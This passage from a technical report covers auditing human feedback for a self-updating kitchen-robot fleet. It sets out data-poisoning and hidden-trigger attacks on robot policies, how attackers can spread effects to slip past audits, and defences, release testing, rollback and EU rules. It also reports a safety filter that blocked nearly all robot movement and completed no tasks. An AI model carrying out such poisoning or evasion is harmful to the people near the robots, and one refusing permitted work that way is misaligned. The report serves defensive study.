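The auditor should inspect the items scored as most helpful as well as those scored as most harmful. If the success label covers only whether the mug reached the rack, a demonstration of reaching past someone's hand may raise measured success because it saves time. The auditor should also add up scores by account and by site. An attacker who spreads an effect over 40 items can keep each score small, but the total for the account may still stand out. These totals are rough, because Agia and colleagues add up individual effects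 and ignore how items interact.

Demonstrations that plant hidden triggers are harder to find. CUPID's score is a sum over the actions in the test attempts, so if a planted demonstration teaches the robot to drop a glass when a red cup is in view, and no test includes a red cup, the score may barely reflect that behavior. The poisoned policies described earlier worked nearly normally without their triggers, so scores based on ordinary tests would reveal little about the planted demonstrations. DataMIL has the same limitation if no held-out demonstration contains the trigger.

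Influence scores become more useful after something has gone wrong. The auditor can use the recording of the dropped glass as the test attempt, set R to −1, and rank the training items by how much they encouraged those actions. The formula allows this without changes, but the experiments here involved no attacker, so they don't show how well it would find planted items.

### Limits on rewards and on sources

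The simplest protection is a limit on the size of each reward. Cutting every reward back to the normal range would have removed most of each change made by the attack that stopped a simulated robot from learning to hop. However, the developer has to know the normal range, and the limit also cuts true extremes. If a broken glass should score −50 and the limit is −5, the robot will learn to treat it like a dropped spoon that scores −5. A limit also does nothing against false success labels, because they have no extreme values.

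A developer can also cap the total weight of each source. Suppose one account in the invented fleet supplies 200 of the 1,000 corrections for a task. A cap equal to the weight of 25 corrections would reduce that account's share from 20% to 25/825, or about 3%, if no other account exceeds the cap. This limits the damage someone can do with one stolen password. The protection depends on accounts belonging to different people, since someone with eight accounts could regain the full weight of 200. The cap also reduces an excellent operator's 200 corrections to the weight of 25.

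An overall cap offers little protection in rare situations. The attacker who needed six false items to make robots reach past people's hands would stay far below the cap of 25. A cap of two items per person in each kind of situation would force that attacker to control three accounts.

### Trimmed averages, and what they throw away

A trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest. If at most k values are false, and k is less than half the total, the result lies between the lowest and highest honest values. A false value above every honest one can remain only if k other values at least as high were dropped. Those values would also be false, so there would have to be at least k + 1 false values.

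Suppose ten people in the invented fleet score a fast way of putting knives away on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight honest scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and two attackers each enter 1. A slower method scores 0.40.

ordinary mean: 4.4 / 10 = 0.44

trimmed mean, dropping two from each end: 2.0 / 6 = 0.33

The average of the honest feedback is 0.30. The robot would switch to the fast method if it used the ordinary mean, but would keep the slow one if it used the trimmed mean.

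Now suppose ten people give honest scores to a quick way of lifting a pan off the hob. Nine give it 0.9, and the tenth gives it 0 because hot oil splashed toward a child. A more careful method scores 0.85.

ordinary mean: 8.1 / 10 = 0.81

trimmed mean, dropping two from each end: 5.4 / 6 = 0.90

The ordinary mean favours the careful method, but the trimmed mean favours the quick one because it discards the only report of the splash. A program can't distinguish a rare hazard from a malicious score using the numbers alone.

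The company could send every safety report to a person before any trimming, and not use the quick method until that person has decided. An attacker could exploit this by filing false warnings to stop the robots from working. In a kitchen, that is usually the better risk to accept, and the log of the arm's movements can help expose false warnings.

Trimming also works badly on success labels. If eight of ten attempts succeeded, dropping the two highest and two lowest labels removes both failures and leaves a success rate of 100%.

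### Assuming an economical attacker

A different approach is to work out what the true rewards might have been and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, developed what they believe was the first such defence against an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible to make a target policy beat every alternative by a margin ε. The defender has a clue, because any alternative that the attacker had to push down will trail the target by exactly ε. Pushing it down further would have required a larger change to the rewards than necessary.

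A robot can wait for a hand to move, with a true reward of 0.8, or reach past it, with a true reward of 0.5. The attacker wants the reward for reaching to be 0.1 higher than the reward for waiting. The smallest change that does this, measured by the sum of squares, lowers the first reward and raises the second by 0.2 each, so the robot receives 0.6 for waiting and 0.7 for reaching.

A defender who knows that ε is 0.1 sees the suspicious gap. The true rewards could be 0.6 + a for waiting and 0.7 − a for reaching, where a is zero or any positive number. If the robot waits with probability p, its expected true reward is

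p × (0.6 + a) + (1 − p) × (0.7 − a) = 0.7 − 0.1p + a × (2p − 1)

If p is below one half, a large enough a can make the reward arbitrarily low. If p is at least one half, the worst case is a = 0, and the best choice is then p = 0.5, which guarantees a reward of 0.65. An undefended robot would always reach, and its true reward would be 0.5.

Banihashem and colleagues prove the general version, that the defended policy's true score is never below its score under the poisoned rewards. In their four-state test, the best policy scored 0.34, the defended policy 0.03 and the attacker's policy −0.42, so the defence recovered about 60% of the score lost to the attack. The figure's caption appears to swap the attacker's true and poisoned scores.

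The guarantee holds only if the environment has a finite list of states and actions with known dynamics, and the attacker changes the rewards no more than necessary. The defender also needs an upper limit on the attacker's margin, ε. If the attacker uses a larger margin than that limit, the robot adopts the target policy as if it had no defence. If nobody has attacked and 0.6 and 0.7 are the true rewards, the defended robot earns 0.65 instead of 0.7. Real feedback is always noisy, and when the team added random noise to the poisoned rewards, the gaps were no longer exact and the defence worked less well. The team also proves that, in some environments, the defended policy can do worse than the attacker's.

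A policy can also do well on average and still be unsafe. Under the optimal defence in the example, the robot still reaches past the hand half the time. A fixed rule against moving near hands would protect people better than any calculation based on rewards that may be wrong.

### Preferences with flipped labels

More recent work assumes a limit on the number of false labels instead of a particular kind of attacker. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) base their defence on the same property as their attack on direct preference optimisation (DPO). For simple policies, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, which depends on how much the two options' features differ and is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each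 comparison could do.

The Trim-K method removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage, without trying to find the false ones. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. If K is at least the number of flipped comparisons, and training stays within a limited distance of the starting policy, the trained policy stays within a calculable distance of the one that clean data would have produced.

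That guarantee limits the total error in the push, which is the sum of the error from flips that survive trimming and the error from clean data that trimming removes. In its simplest form, this limit is never smaller than the corresponding limit for ordinary training, so experiments have to show whether trimming helps.

Yang and colleagues used 160,000 text comparisons and flipped 30% of them, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows the distance between each trained policy and the policy trained on clean data, so lower is better.

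| Labels | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker flips the comparisons with the greatest potential for damage | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Random flips | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| No flips, but K still set to 30% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The top row is the ideal case for Trim-K because the method removes exactly the comparisons that the attacker flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing that data, as the bottom row shows.

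An attacker with a specific target policy chooses flips differently. Against that attack, Trim-K alone left the weights slightly further from the clean ones than ordinary DPO did (32.3 against 30.7). It helped only when combined with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. With that penalty, adding Trim-K to ordinary DPO reduced the distance by about 9%, from 0.1296 to 0.1176. With smaller attacks, the penalty and the lost data could do more harm than the flips.

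Trim-K could do more harm when used for a robot. It removes comparisons between the most different recordings, and a recording of a robot spilling hot oil may differ more from one without a spill than two ordinary ways of holding a pan differ from each other. Removing such pairs would discard some of the clearest safety lessons. The proofs also don't cover networks as complex as a VLA.

### How much tampering to assume

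All these defences need an assumption about the attacker, and most also need a number, such as the maximum number of labels the attacker can flip. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives the learner this maximum and considers an attacker who sees each true label before deciding whether to flip it. The learner gets one label per attempt and can't ask for another. A fleet operator, however, can pay a second labeller, which is often a better use of money than a more cautious algorithm.

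Collecting more data doesn't remove the need to limit the effect of the most influential items. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) bounds the error of a reward model trained on comparisons, some of which are false. Part of the bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the rest depends on the share that is false, not on the total number.

The invented fleet could estimate its limit from random checks. If reviewers find five false items in a random sample of 250, the estimated rate is 2%, and the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 4.6%. For 10,000 items, the company might plan for 460 false ones.

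An overall rate like this is a poor guide to rare situations, such as the hand over the rack. Planning for six false items among the twenty there would mean trimming nearly a third of the sample, perhaps including the only true report of an injury. The company should leave such situations to human reviewers and use the statistical defences only for chores with enough honest data to lose some.

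## Releasing, holding back or undoing an update

Human review and cautious training methods will still let some bad items through. The company can catch some of the damage later by testing each new policy before all 200 robots receive it. In the invented fleet, a weekly release could take five steps:

1. Reviewers inspect a random sample of the week's feedback items.
2. The company trains a candidate policy, which no robot uses yet.
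3. Testers compare the candidate with the current policy on trusted tests.
4. A few robots run the candidate in real kitchens, while the others keep the current policy.
5. The company extends the release in stages or withdraws the candidate.

The company can stop at any step, but the consequences are worse the later it stops. A batch that fails inspection takes up some hours of review, while a policy that fails in people's homes has already acted there and produced feedback of its own.

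### How many items to inspect

If a share p of the items is bad, a random sample of n items contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one bad item, that probability has to be at most 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Share of bad items | Items to inspect | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
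| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

The formula assumes a very large batch. For a batch of 10,000, about 2,590 items would be enough in the last row, and 294 in the row above it.

Including a bad item in the sample helps only if the reviewer recognises it. A reviewer who notices half of the bad items has a 78% chance of finding one among 299, and would need 598 items for a 95% chance. No sample is large enough if the bad items look right in the recording. For example, a mug might lean where the camera can't see it, or a customer might have pulled a hand away only when the robot reached. *No Free Checker* describes a person's verdict as the label closest to the intended task, but a person can judge only what the recording shows.

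A random sample is also a poor way to find an attack on a rare situation. If six of the 10,000 items are false labels about a hand over the rack, a sample of 299 has only a 17% chance of including any of them. This is another reason to review rare and dangerous situations in full.

If a sample of 299 items contains no bad ones, probably at most about 1% of the batch is bad, which could still be 100 items in a batch of 10,000. If the sample contains one bad item, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Holding the batch and checking everything else from that item's account, device and software version is more useful than just revising the limit.

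### What 300 perfect attempts can prove

The same arithmetic applies to tests of the policy. A policy that fails in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent attempts without a failure, so passing all 300 rules out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. If every robot in the invented fleet encountered a hand over the rack once a day, a 1% failure rate would mean two robots a day reaching past someone's hand. Ruling out failure rates above 0.1% at the same confidence would take 2,995 attempts without a failure.

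The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose testers set up ten kitchen layouts and run the candidate 30 times in each. If the layout largely determines whether the robot fails, the 300 attempts provide little more information than ten would. Ten layouts without a failure are compatible with failure in 26% of all layouts. Testers would learn more by moving the furniture between attempts.

### Comparing two policies with few attempts

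The current policy probably fails sometimes too, so the company mainly needs to know whether the candidate is worse. Robot researchers often run only 10 to 60 attempts per policy because someone has to reset the scene each time. A conventional statistical test requires them to choose the number of attempts in advance. If they keep adding attempts and retesting whenever the result is unclear, they are more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist.

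In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed STEP, a test that lets people check the results after every pair of attempts. The tester chooses a maximum number of pairs and an acceptable risk of a false result, such as 5%. The program spreads that risk over the possible stopping points, so with a maximum of 50 pairs it can allot 0.1 percentage points to each. It then calculates which combinations of successes would justify stopping because they would be so unlikely if the new policy were no better. After each pair, the tester looks up the current count to see whether to stop or continue.

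On a real two-armed robot, Snyder and colleagues compared an early and a late version of a towel-folding policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of attempts. The STEP test needed 19 to 23 attempts with each version to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number allowed. Smaller differences were much harder to detect. Two vision-language-action models put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of attempts, and the result was still undecided after 100 attempts with each. A company that takes an undecided result to mean that an update is no worse could release a slightly worse policy every week.

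Scores for partial completion carry more information than success labels. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) describe N-SCORE, a test for any score between 0 and 1. The evidence for the candidate starts at 1, and after each pair of attempts the program multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (candidate's score − current policy's score)

The program sets ξ, a number between 0 and 1, from earlier pairs only. If the candidate is no better, the evidence does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The test therefore stops and declares the candidate better when the evidence reaches 20. If the candidate always scores 0.8, the current policy always scores 0.5, and ξ stays at 0.5, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.15, which takes it past 20 after 22 pairs.

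On five real tasks, N-SCORE used 286 attempts in total, compared with 500 for a test of fixed size and 376 for STEP with success labels. For cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, success labels left the comparison undecided after 50 attempts per policy, while partial scores settled it after 29 and 36 respectively. The scores have to count damage as well as progress, or the test will quickly favour a policy that gets further while spilling more.

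Before a release, the company may be satisfied if the candidate is not much worse than the current version. Adding 0.05 to each difference in the formula would test whether the candidate's average score is at most 0.05 below the current version's, with the same 5% risk. STEP and N-SCORE both assume that the attempts are independent and that conditions don't change.

Simulated attempts can replace some real ones if testers correct for the simulator's errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small set of attempts both on a real robot and in a matching simulation, then many more in simulation alone:

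estimated success = average of the extra simulated attempts + average of (real − simulated) in the paired attempts

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 extra simulations. In 50 paired attempts, it succeeds 80% of the time on the robot and 88% in simulation. The simulation therefore overestimates success by 8 percentage points in the paired attempts, so the estimate of the real success rate is 90 − 8 = 82%. The method reduced the number of real attempts needed for an equally precise result by 20–25%, but gave no benefit when the simulation was too unlike reality.

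### A higher success rate can hide a worse failure

The overall success rate may hide the most important difference. *CriticHack* (2026) compared policies on a real robot arm after training them from the same starting policy with different rewards. Three training runs used a reward model called Robometer, and three used a completion reward. In each of 120 rounds, the testers ran the starting policy, one policy trained with Robometer and one trained with the completion reward, in random order.

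The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of attempts, the Robometer policies in 17.5% and the completion policies in 20.0%. By success rate, both kinds of training helped and the choice of reward made little difference. But in 26 rounds only the Robometer policy failed by going for the wrong object, compared with nine rounds in which only the completion policy did. The testers had chosen wrong-object failures as their main measure before the first attempt, so they could not have picked it for its striking result.

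A policy can also look safe because it does nothing. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report that their safety filter removed 98–100% of rule violations on five simulated tasks, mostly by cancelling the robot's movements. The robot completed none of the tasks. Release tests should therefore measure safety and task completion together.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends checking after each update that the robot has kept its old abilities and recovers from failures more reliably. It also recommends checking that these results hold with different batches of objects and over sustained operation. In the invented fleet, a candidate trained mainly on new feedback about knives would still have to be able to put away mugs.

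The testers should not know which policy they are watching. RoboArena, for example, uses double-blind comparisons. The testers should also write down the release rule before they begin. For example, the company could require that a candidate score on average no more than 0.05 below the current policy and make no contact with a hand in 300 varied attempts. It could then reject any candidate that fails either requirement, instead of repeating the tests until one goes well.

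### Trying the candidate on a few robots

Software companies often send a new version to a small share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) applies this practice, called a canary release, to robots and other systems with AI components. Before that, the company can run the new policy in shadow mode, where it calculates movements but the current policy controls the robot. This is safe, but once the two policies choose different movements, the company can't see what would have happened next under the new one. For high-risk tasks, *Physical AI* recommends starting in simulation or a restricted workspace and gradually widening the robot's operation.

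In the invented fleet, ten robots would return about 500 feedback items in a week. If each item covered one independent attempt and none contained a serious failure, the serious failure rate would probably be below 0.6%. The company should choose the ten robots at random from those whose owners have agreed, because choosing only robots in tidy kitchens would make the candidate look better than it is.

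The company should also compare the ten robots with others running the current policy during the same week. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that conditions can change during a comparison, and that the change that prompted an update may also have corrupted it. In a holiday week, for example, kitchens are fuller and robots may break more glasses under any policy. A comparison with the previous week would then make the candidate policy look worse than it is.

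Automatic monitors can help people notice problems sooner. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that look for inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress without needing examples of failure. The company should keep feedback from the ten robots out of the main dataset until it has decided whether to accept the candidate. Otherwise, a bad policy's attempts could influence the next policy even after the company withdraws the bad one.

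Stopping a bad candidate before release is still better than relying on withdrawing it later. Qin and colleagues added noise to twelve candidate policies for a simulated task in which two arms put a peg in a hole. A check on separate test episodes stopped all twelve, which was almost certain because the noise did more damage than the check allowed. When the damaged policies were deployed instead, a program withdrew any policy whose reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught nine of the twelve, and the three it missed were all those from one of the four training runs.

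The check before release also rejected 22.5% of the candidates without added noise, with rates from 0% to 50% across the four runs. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because ordinary training can also make a policy worse. Either way, a company that releases weekly should expect to skip some weeks.

### What a rollback has to restore

A rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Restoring only the policy's weights may leave the cause of the problem in place.

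| What to restore | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Policy weights | The robots keep the bad behaviour |
| Reward model and value function | The next round of training rewards the same behaviour again |
| Stored feedback | Bad items, and attempts by the bad policy, return in the next round |
| Memories and written skills | Robots with the old weights still act on false notes |
| Reference scores | The next candidate competes against a policy that no longer runs |
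| Copies on other robots | A robot that was switched off comes back with the bad policy |

*Dejavu* (2025) shows why the table should include memories. Its robot uses a vision-language-action model whose weights never change after deployment. A separate program searches a growing bank of past experience and adjusts each action the model proposes. Reloading the model's weights would not undo anything the robot has learned since deployment, because all of that learning is stored outside the weights.

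Reference scores are easy to forget when undoing an update. When Qin and colleagues restored an earlier policy, their program did not rebuild the record of the best version so far, so the policy's reference score could belong to a candidate that the rollback had removed.

The company also has to know which policy each robot is running. In *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe how a crash can make the log wrong. A robot switches to a new version for a trial, and the program measuring the trial crashes on an unexpected time format. The log records a failed release, but the robot keeps running the new version. Every feedback item from that robot then carries the wrong policy version, and an auditor tracing a later accident will examine the wrong policy.

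The proposed remedy is a fixed order of steps. Before switching to the new version, the program saves what it needs to restore the old one and sets a deadline for the trial. If anything goes wrong, it restores the old version and only then logs the result. If restoring fails, it logs that too, so that a person knows to check the robot.

The team caused 600 software faults with the new method and 600 with the usual one, which leaves a half-finished release running. The log matched the running version every time with the new method, but in only 200 of 600 cases with the usual one. This rate of exactly a third suggests that the kind of fault determined the outcome and that another mix of faults would give a different rate. The method does not cover a computer that shuts down during a rollback, and the team did not test it on a fleet.

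In the invented fleet, each robot could check its policy version against the company's signed list before it moves. This would stop a robot that had been unplugged for a month from starting work with a withdrawn policy.

### Three ways to undo what a policy has learned

Returning to an old version is the fastest way to stop the harm. It works only if that version predates the bad feedback, so the company should keep versions from many months back. It also discards everything good that the robots have learned since. Qin and colleagues also note that the old policy's competence depends on conditions that may have changed since its training. For example, an old kitchen policy may never have seen a dish rack that the company shipped later.

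The experimental evidence that rollback helps is modest. In a simulated task, reward recovered after about one further round of training whether or not the program restored the old policy. However, the policies had been damaged with noise, and ordinary training can repair that kind of damage. Bad feedback would probably do more lasting harm, because each new round would teach the bad behaviour again.

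Retraining without the suspect items takes longer but deals with the cause. With RECAP's clean restart, this takes no more work than an ordinary round, as long as the company also leaves out later data that the bad items tainted.

The bookshelf experiment with CUPID is good evidence that removing the right demonstrations can change a robot's behaviour, although those demonstrations were honest, not planted to avoid detection. Retraining can also change the results by chance. Qin and colleagues found that a single method's best success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending only on the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. After retraining, the company should therefore test for the specific bad behaviour, because a change in overall success could be luck.

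Approximate removal, often called machine unlearning, tries to cancel an item's effect without retraining. One way is to use the influence formula to estimate how the weights would have moved if the item had never been there:

new weights ≈ old weights + H⁻¹∇ℓ / n

In the earlier example of the mug released too high, the formula lowers the release height from 3 cm to 3 − 9/10 = 2.1 cm. Retraining without the high demonstration would lower it to exactly 2 cm, so approximate removal leaves a tenth of that demonstration's effect in place. It is likely to be less exact for a large network than in this simple case.

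Approximate removal has the weakest evidence of the three for robots. In the closest experiments, further training on clean data did not reliably remove planted behaviour. Further training is a cruder method than the influence formula, so these results do not show that the formula would also fail. But a company could confirm that the formula had worked only by testing for the bad behaviour or by retraining for comparison, and retraining would make the approximation unnecessary.

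A sensible order for the invented fleet would be to return all robots to an old version the same day, then retrain without the suspect items and put the result through the full release process. Approximate removal might be worth trying where retraining costs too much, for example in a system that has updated the same network for months without saving earlier versions.

### What the law requires in the European Union

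The EU's AI Act contains rules that fit this problem closely, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. They cover AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

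*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules and changed how they apply to machinery. Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the rules on logging, feedback loops, poisoning, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

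| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already has some rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and must allow them to be corrected at any time to keep them safe. Where software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data about the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years after each upload. A feedback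 audit's provenance records and version logs would supply much of the required information.

A robot's classification determines whether these duties apply to it. The Machinery Regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU laws cover, so the invented company would first have to find out which law applies to a kitchen robot. The high-risk rules also depend partly on whether the AI is a safety component. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, AI intended solely for convenience or better performance does not perform a safety function. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, which could well cover a policy controlling a robot that carries knives past someone at the sink.

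The AI Act generally exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules start to apply, until its design changes significantly. A company that retrains its policy every week would have to decide which updates count as significant changes and be able to defend those decisions.

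## Testing whether the audit works

A company that has to defend its weekly updates needs evidence that its audit catches bad feedback. It can get this evidence by planting bad items in the feedback and counting how many the audit catches. The audit's ordinary records aren't enough, because a week with few rejected items could mean either that the feedback was sound or that the audit missed the errors.

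### Planting bad items on purpose

In the invented fleet, testers could copy one week's 10,000 feedback items, relabel 50 failed attempts in the copy as successes and run the audit on it. The catch rate is the share of those 50 that the audit flags. The false-block rate is the share of good items that it flags. Testers need both, because an audit that flagged everything would have a perfect catch rate. They should also look at some of the flagged items they did not plant, since the week's feedback may contain errors that nobody knew about.

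Nothing from the copy should reach a policy that runs in people's homes. The company could test its human reviewers by mixing a few planted items, like the seeded items for labellers, into their real work. A program would remove the planted items before training.

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built bad cases to test success checkers, the hand-written rules that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task. A language model compared each task's instruction with the checker's code, looked for situations where the two might not match, and wrote short programs to create those situations in the simulator. In one, the robot held a computer mouse 21 cm above a stand and received the command to open its gripper. The checker counted the mouse as placed on the stand because it tested neither the mouse's height nor whether the gripper had let go.

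A second model then judged pictures of each scene without seeing the code, so the checker's logic could not influence it. The language model proposed 568 cases across 142 tasks. The checkers gave the predicted verdict in 183, and these contained 61 distinct errors. The checker accepted a failure in 40 of the errors and rejected a success in the other 21. Two people confirmed all 61. They also checked 50 of the cases the second model had dismissed and found no errors. A feedback audit also needs to check a sample of the cases its reviewers dismiss.

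These results show that the errors were real, but not how many others the method missed. Planting errors can measure that, but only for errors like the planted ones. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that a detector can score well on manufactured failures by recognising traces of how they were made. They tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, using balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, on which guessing scores 0.50. Guardian, a model built to detect robot failures, scored 0.85 on failures that its own developers had made by editing successful attempts, but averaged 0.63 overall.

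The best of the 13 models averaged 0.77. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a newer judge that reached 95.2% on one test set, but warns that this does not prove such training brings general improvements. Testers in the invented fleet should therefore plant several kinds of bad item, including real mistakes from earlier weeks, and report results for each kind separately.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose someone has tampered with 50 of the invented fleet's 10,000 items, and the audit's detector has a catch rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 5%.

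real alarms: 50 × 0.90 = 45

false alarms: 9,950 × 0.05 = 497.5

share of alarms that are real: 45 / 542.5 = 8%

A reviewer who opens the 543 flagged items will find about 11 untampered items for every tampered one. False alarms outnumber real ones because tampering is rare, even though the detector is fairly accurate. If 500 items were tampered with, 49% of the alarms would be real, compared with under 1% if only five were.

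The weekly number of alarms is also a poor sign of an attack. The attack adds only 43 alarms to the about 500 that the detector would raise in a week without any tampering, and chance alone would typically move that weekly number by about 22 in either direction.

The share of tampered items among those that pass the audit can be falsely reassuring. The audit accepts about 9,458 items, and only five, or 0.05%, are tampered with. But in the earlier example of a hand over the rack, four well-chosen false labels were enough to reverse the robot's choice.

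### What a second check adds

The company could add a second check with the same two rates and block an item only if both checks flag it. If the checks are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, the second check would confirm 90% of the real alarms but only 5% of the false ones, and 62% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the audit would miss nearly ten tampered items a week instead of five. The company could instead block an item if either check flags it, which would catch almost all the tampered items but raise over 1,000 alarms.

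Real checks often share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model managed 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

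effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. With nine models and the measured φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

The table applies the same correlation to the two checks in the invented fleet. That correlation comes from questions about text, so it only illustrates what might happen with robots. The numbers are weekly averages.

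| Rule for blocking an item | Tampered items caught, of 50 | Good items blocked | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 45.0 | 498 | 8% |
| Both flag it, independent errors | 40.5 | 25 | 62% |
| Both flag it, correlation of 0.391 | 42.3 | 210 | 17% |
| Both flag it, identical errors | 45.0 | 498 | 8% |
| Either flags it, independent errors | 49.5 | 970 | 5% |

Two checks that use the same camera are no more independent than two labellers who use the same camera. Two checks built on the same model are likely to repeat that model's mistakes. Even different models can share a weakness if they use the same video. None of the models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on whether parts had made contact, which is hard to see. A majority vote of the best three models cost about three times as much as the best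 model alone and scored 0.78 overall, compared with 0.76 for the best model, but it scored 0.55 on the assembly tasks.

Navasardyan and colleagues also measured the overlap between two models' errors, by dividing the number of attempts that both misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The average was 0.28, and they conclude that the models mostly fail on different attempts. But the two best models were each wrong about a quarter of the time, and their overlap was 0.27, nearly twice the 0.14 expected if their errors were independent.

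As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that consistently make the same mistake never contradict each other, so comparing their answers can't expose it. Testers can expose it by planting items they know are bad. If they plant 200, two independent checks that each catch 90% should both miss about two of the same items. If both miss the same nine, the correlation between their misses is probably close to the one Kohli found.

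A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first, such as the load on the robot's wrist. Similarly, in *SoK*, a review of robot security, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest choosing a monitoring program that fails in different ways from the robot's policy. If both are built on language models, one attack may get past both.

### How the resulting policy behaves

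A policy can still be unsafe when the audit catches most of the bad feedback, because the few bad items it misses may be the most influential. Testers should therefore also train policies on the test data and run them in a simulator or a closed laboratory.

| Training data | Robot reaches past a hand | Robot completes ordinary chores |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no audit | 1% | 90% |
| Clean, audited | 1% | 87% |
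| With planted items, no audit | 41% | 90% |
| With planted items, audited | 5% | 87% |

The planted items raise the rate of reaching past a hand by 40 percentage points. The audit prevents 36 of those points, or 90% of the increase, but lowers performance on ordinary chores by three points. Gong and colleagues found that few studies of defences measure this kind of loss, although a robot that performs worse can itself be dangerous. Each row needs several training runs because results can vary widely by chance.

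Success on ordinary chores does not reveal the attack, as in the earlier experiments with altered demonstrations. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a poisoned policy kept its usual success rate of about 50% on ordinary instructions. Testers who look for the planted behaviour itself also need to know how often it appears without an attack. *No Free Checker* describes a tool, Provael, that reports this baseline beside every attack result. On the one policy measured so far, Provael counted two of 50 attempts as unsafe when nobody had attacked the robot.

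The rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded needs testing too. When Song and colleagues repaired the faulty checkers and rescored the same attempts, the verdict changed on up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts. On a task that required touching a bell, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%. They tested the repaired checkers on all 61 errors and on 1,233 expert attempts that the checkers had to accept. Whenever the invented company changes its audit, it could run the new version on all the bad items it has ever planted and a set of items known to be good.

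### A four-step protocol

Liu and colleagues propose a four-step protocol for testing attacks and defences on robots that plan with a learned model of the world. All four steps can be applied to feedback.

Testers first state where the attack enters the system and what it is meant to corrupt. In the invented fleet, they could enter a false label through a contractor's account or write it directly into the database. A label written directly into the database would have no valid signature, so the provenance check would catch it before anyone looked at the recording. That would usefully test the signatures, but it wouldn't test how well the audit judges labels.

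The second step is to log predictions and outcomes. For a robot that plans, the log would contain the future it predicted, the safety decision and what then happened. Testers can then count the unsafe actions that the system predicted would be safe. Liu and colleagues found no public benchmark that supplies such records. For feedback, the log would contain the audit's risk estimate and verdict for each item, the correct answer and the policy's later behaviour. If 30% of the items with an estimated risk of 10% turn out to be false, the audit is underestimating the risk.

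The tests should also include attacks that adapt to the defence and to the situation. Because an attack may work only in certain conditions, Liu and colleagues recommend searching for the worst combinations instead of averaging over a fixed set. According to *No Free Checker*, published in September 2026, roboticists had not yet run such a search against a learned reward model.

For a feedback audit, an adaptive attacker is someone who knows the audit exists. This is realistic, since contractors hear about it in training and may notice which of their items come back for review. The company could give a separate team a description of the audit, an isolated copy of the data and a limit on how many items they may alter. A second team would get the same task without the description. If the informed team does much better, the audit depends too heavily on secrecy.

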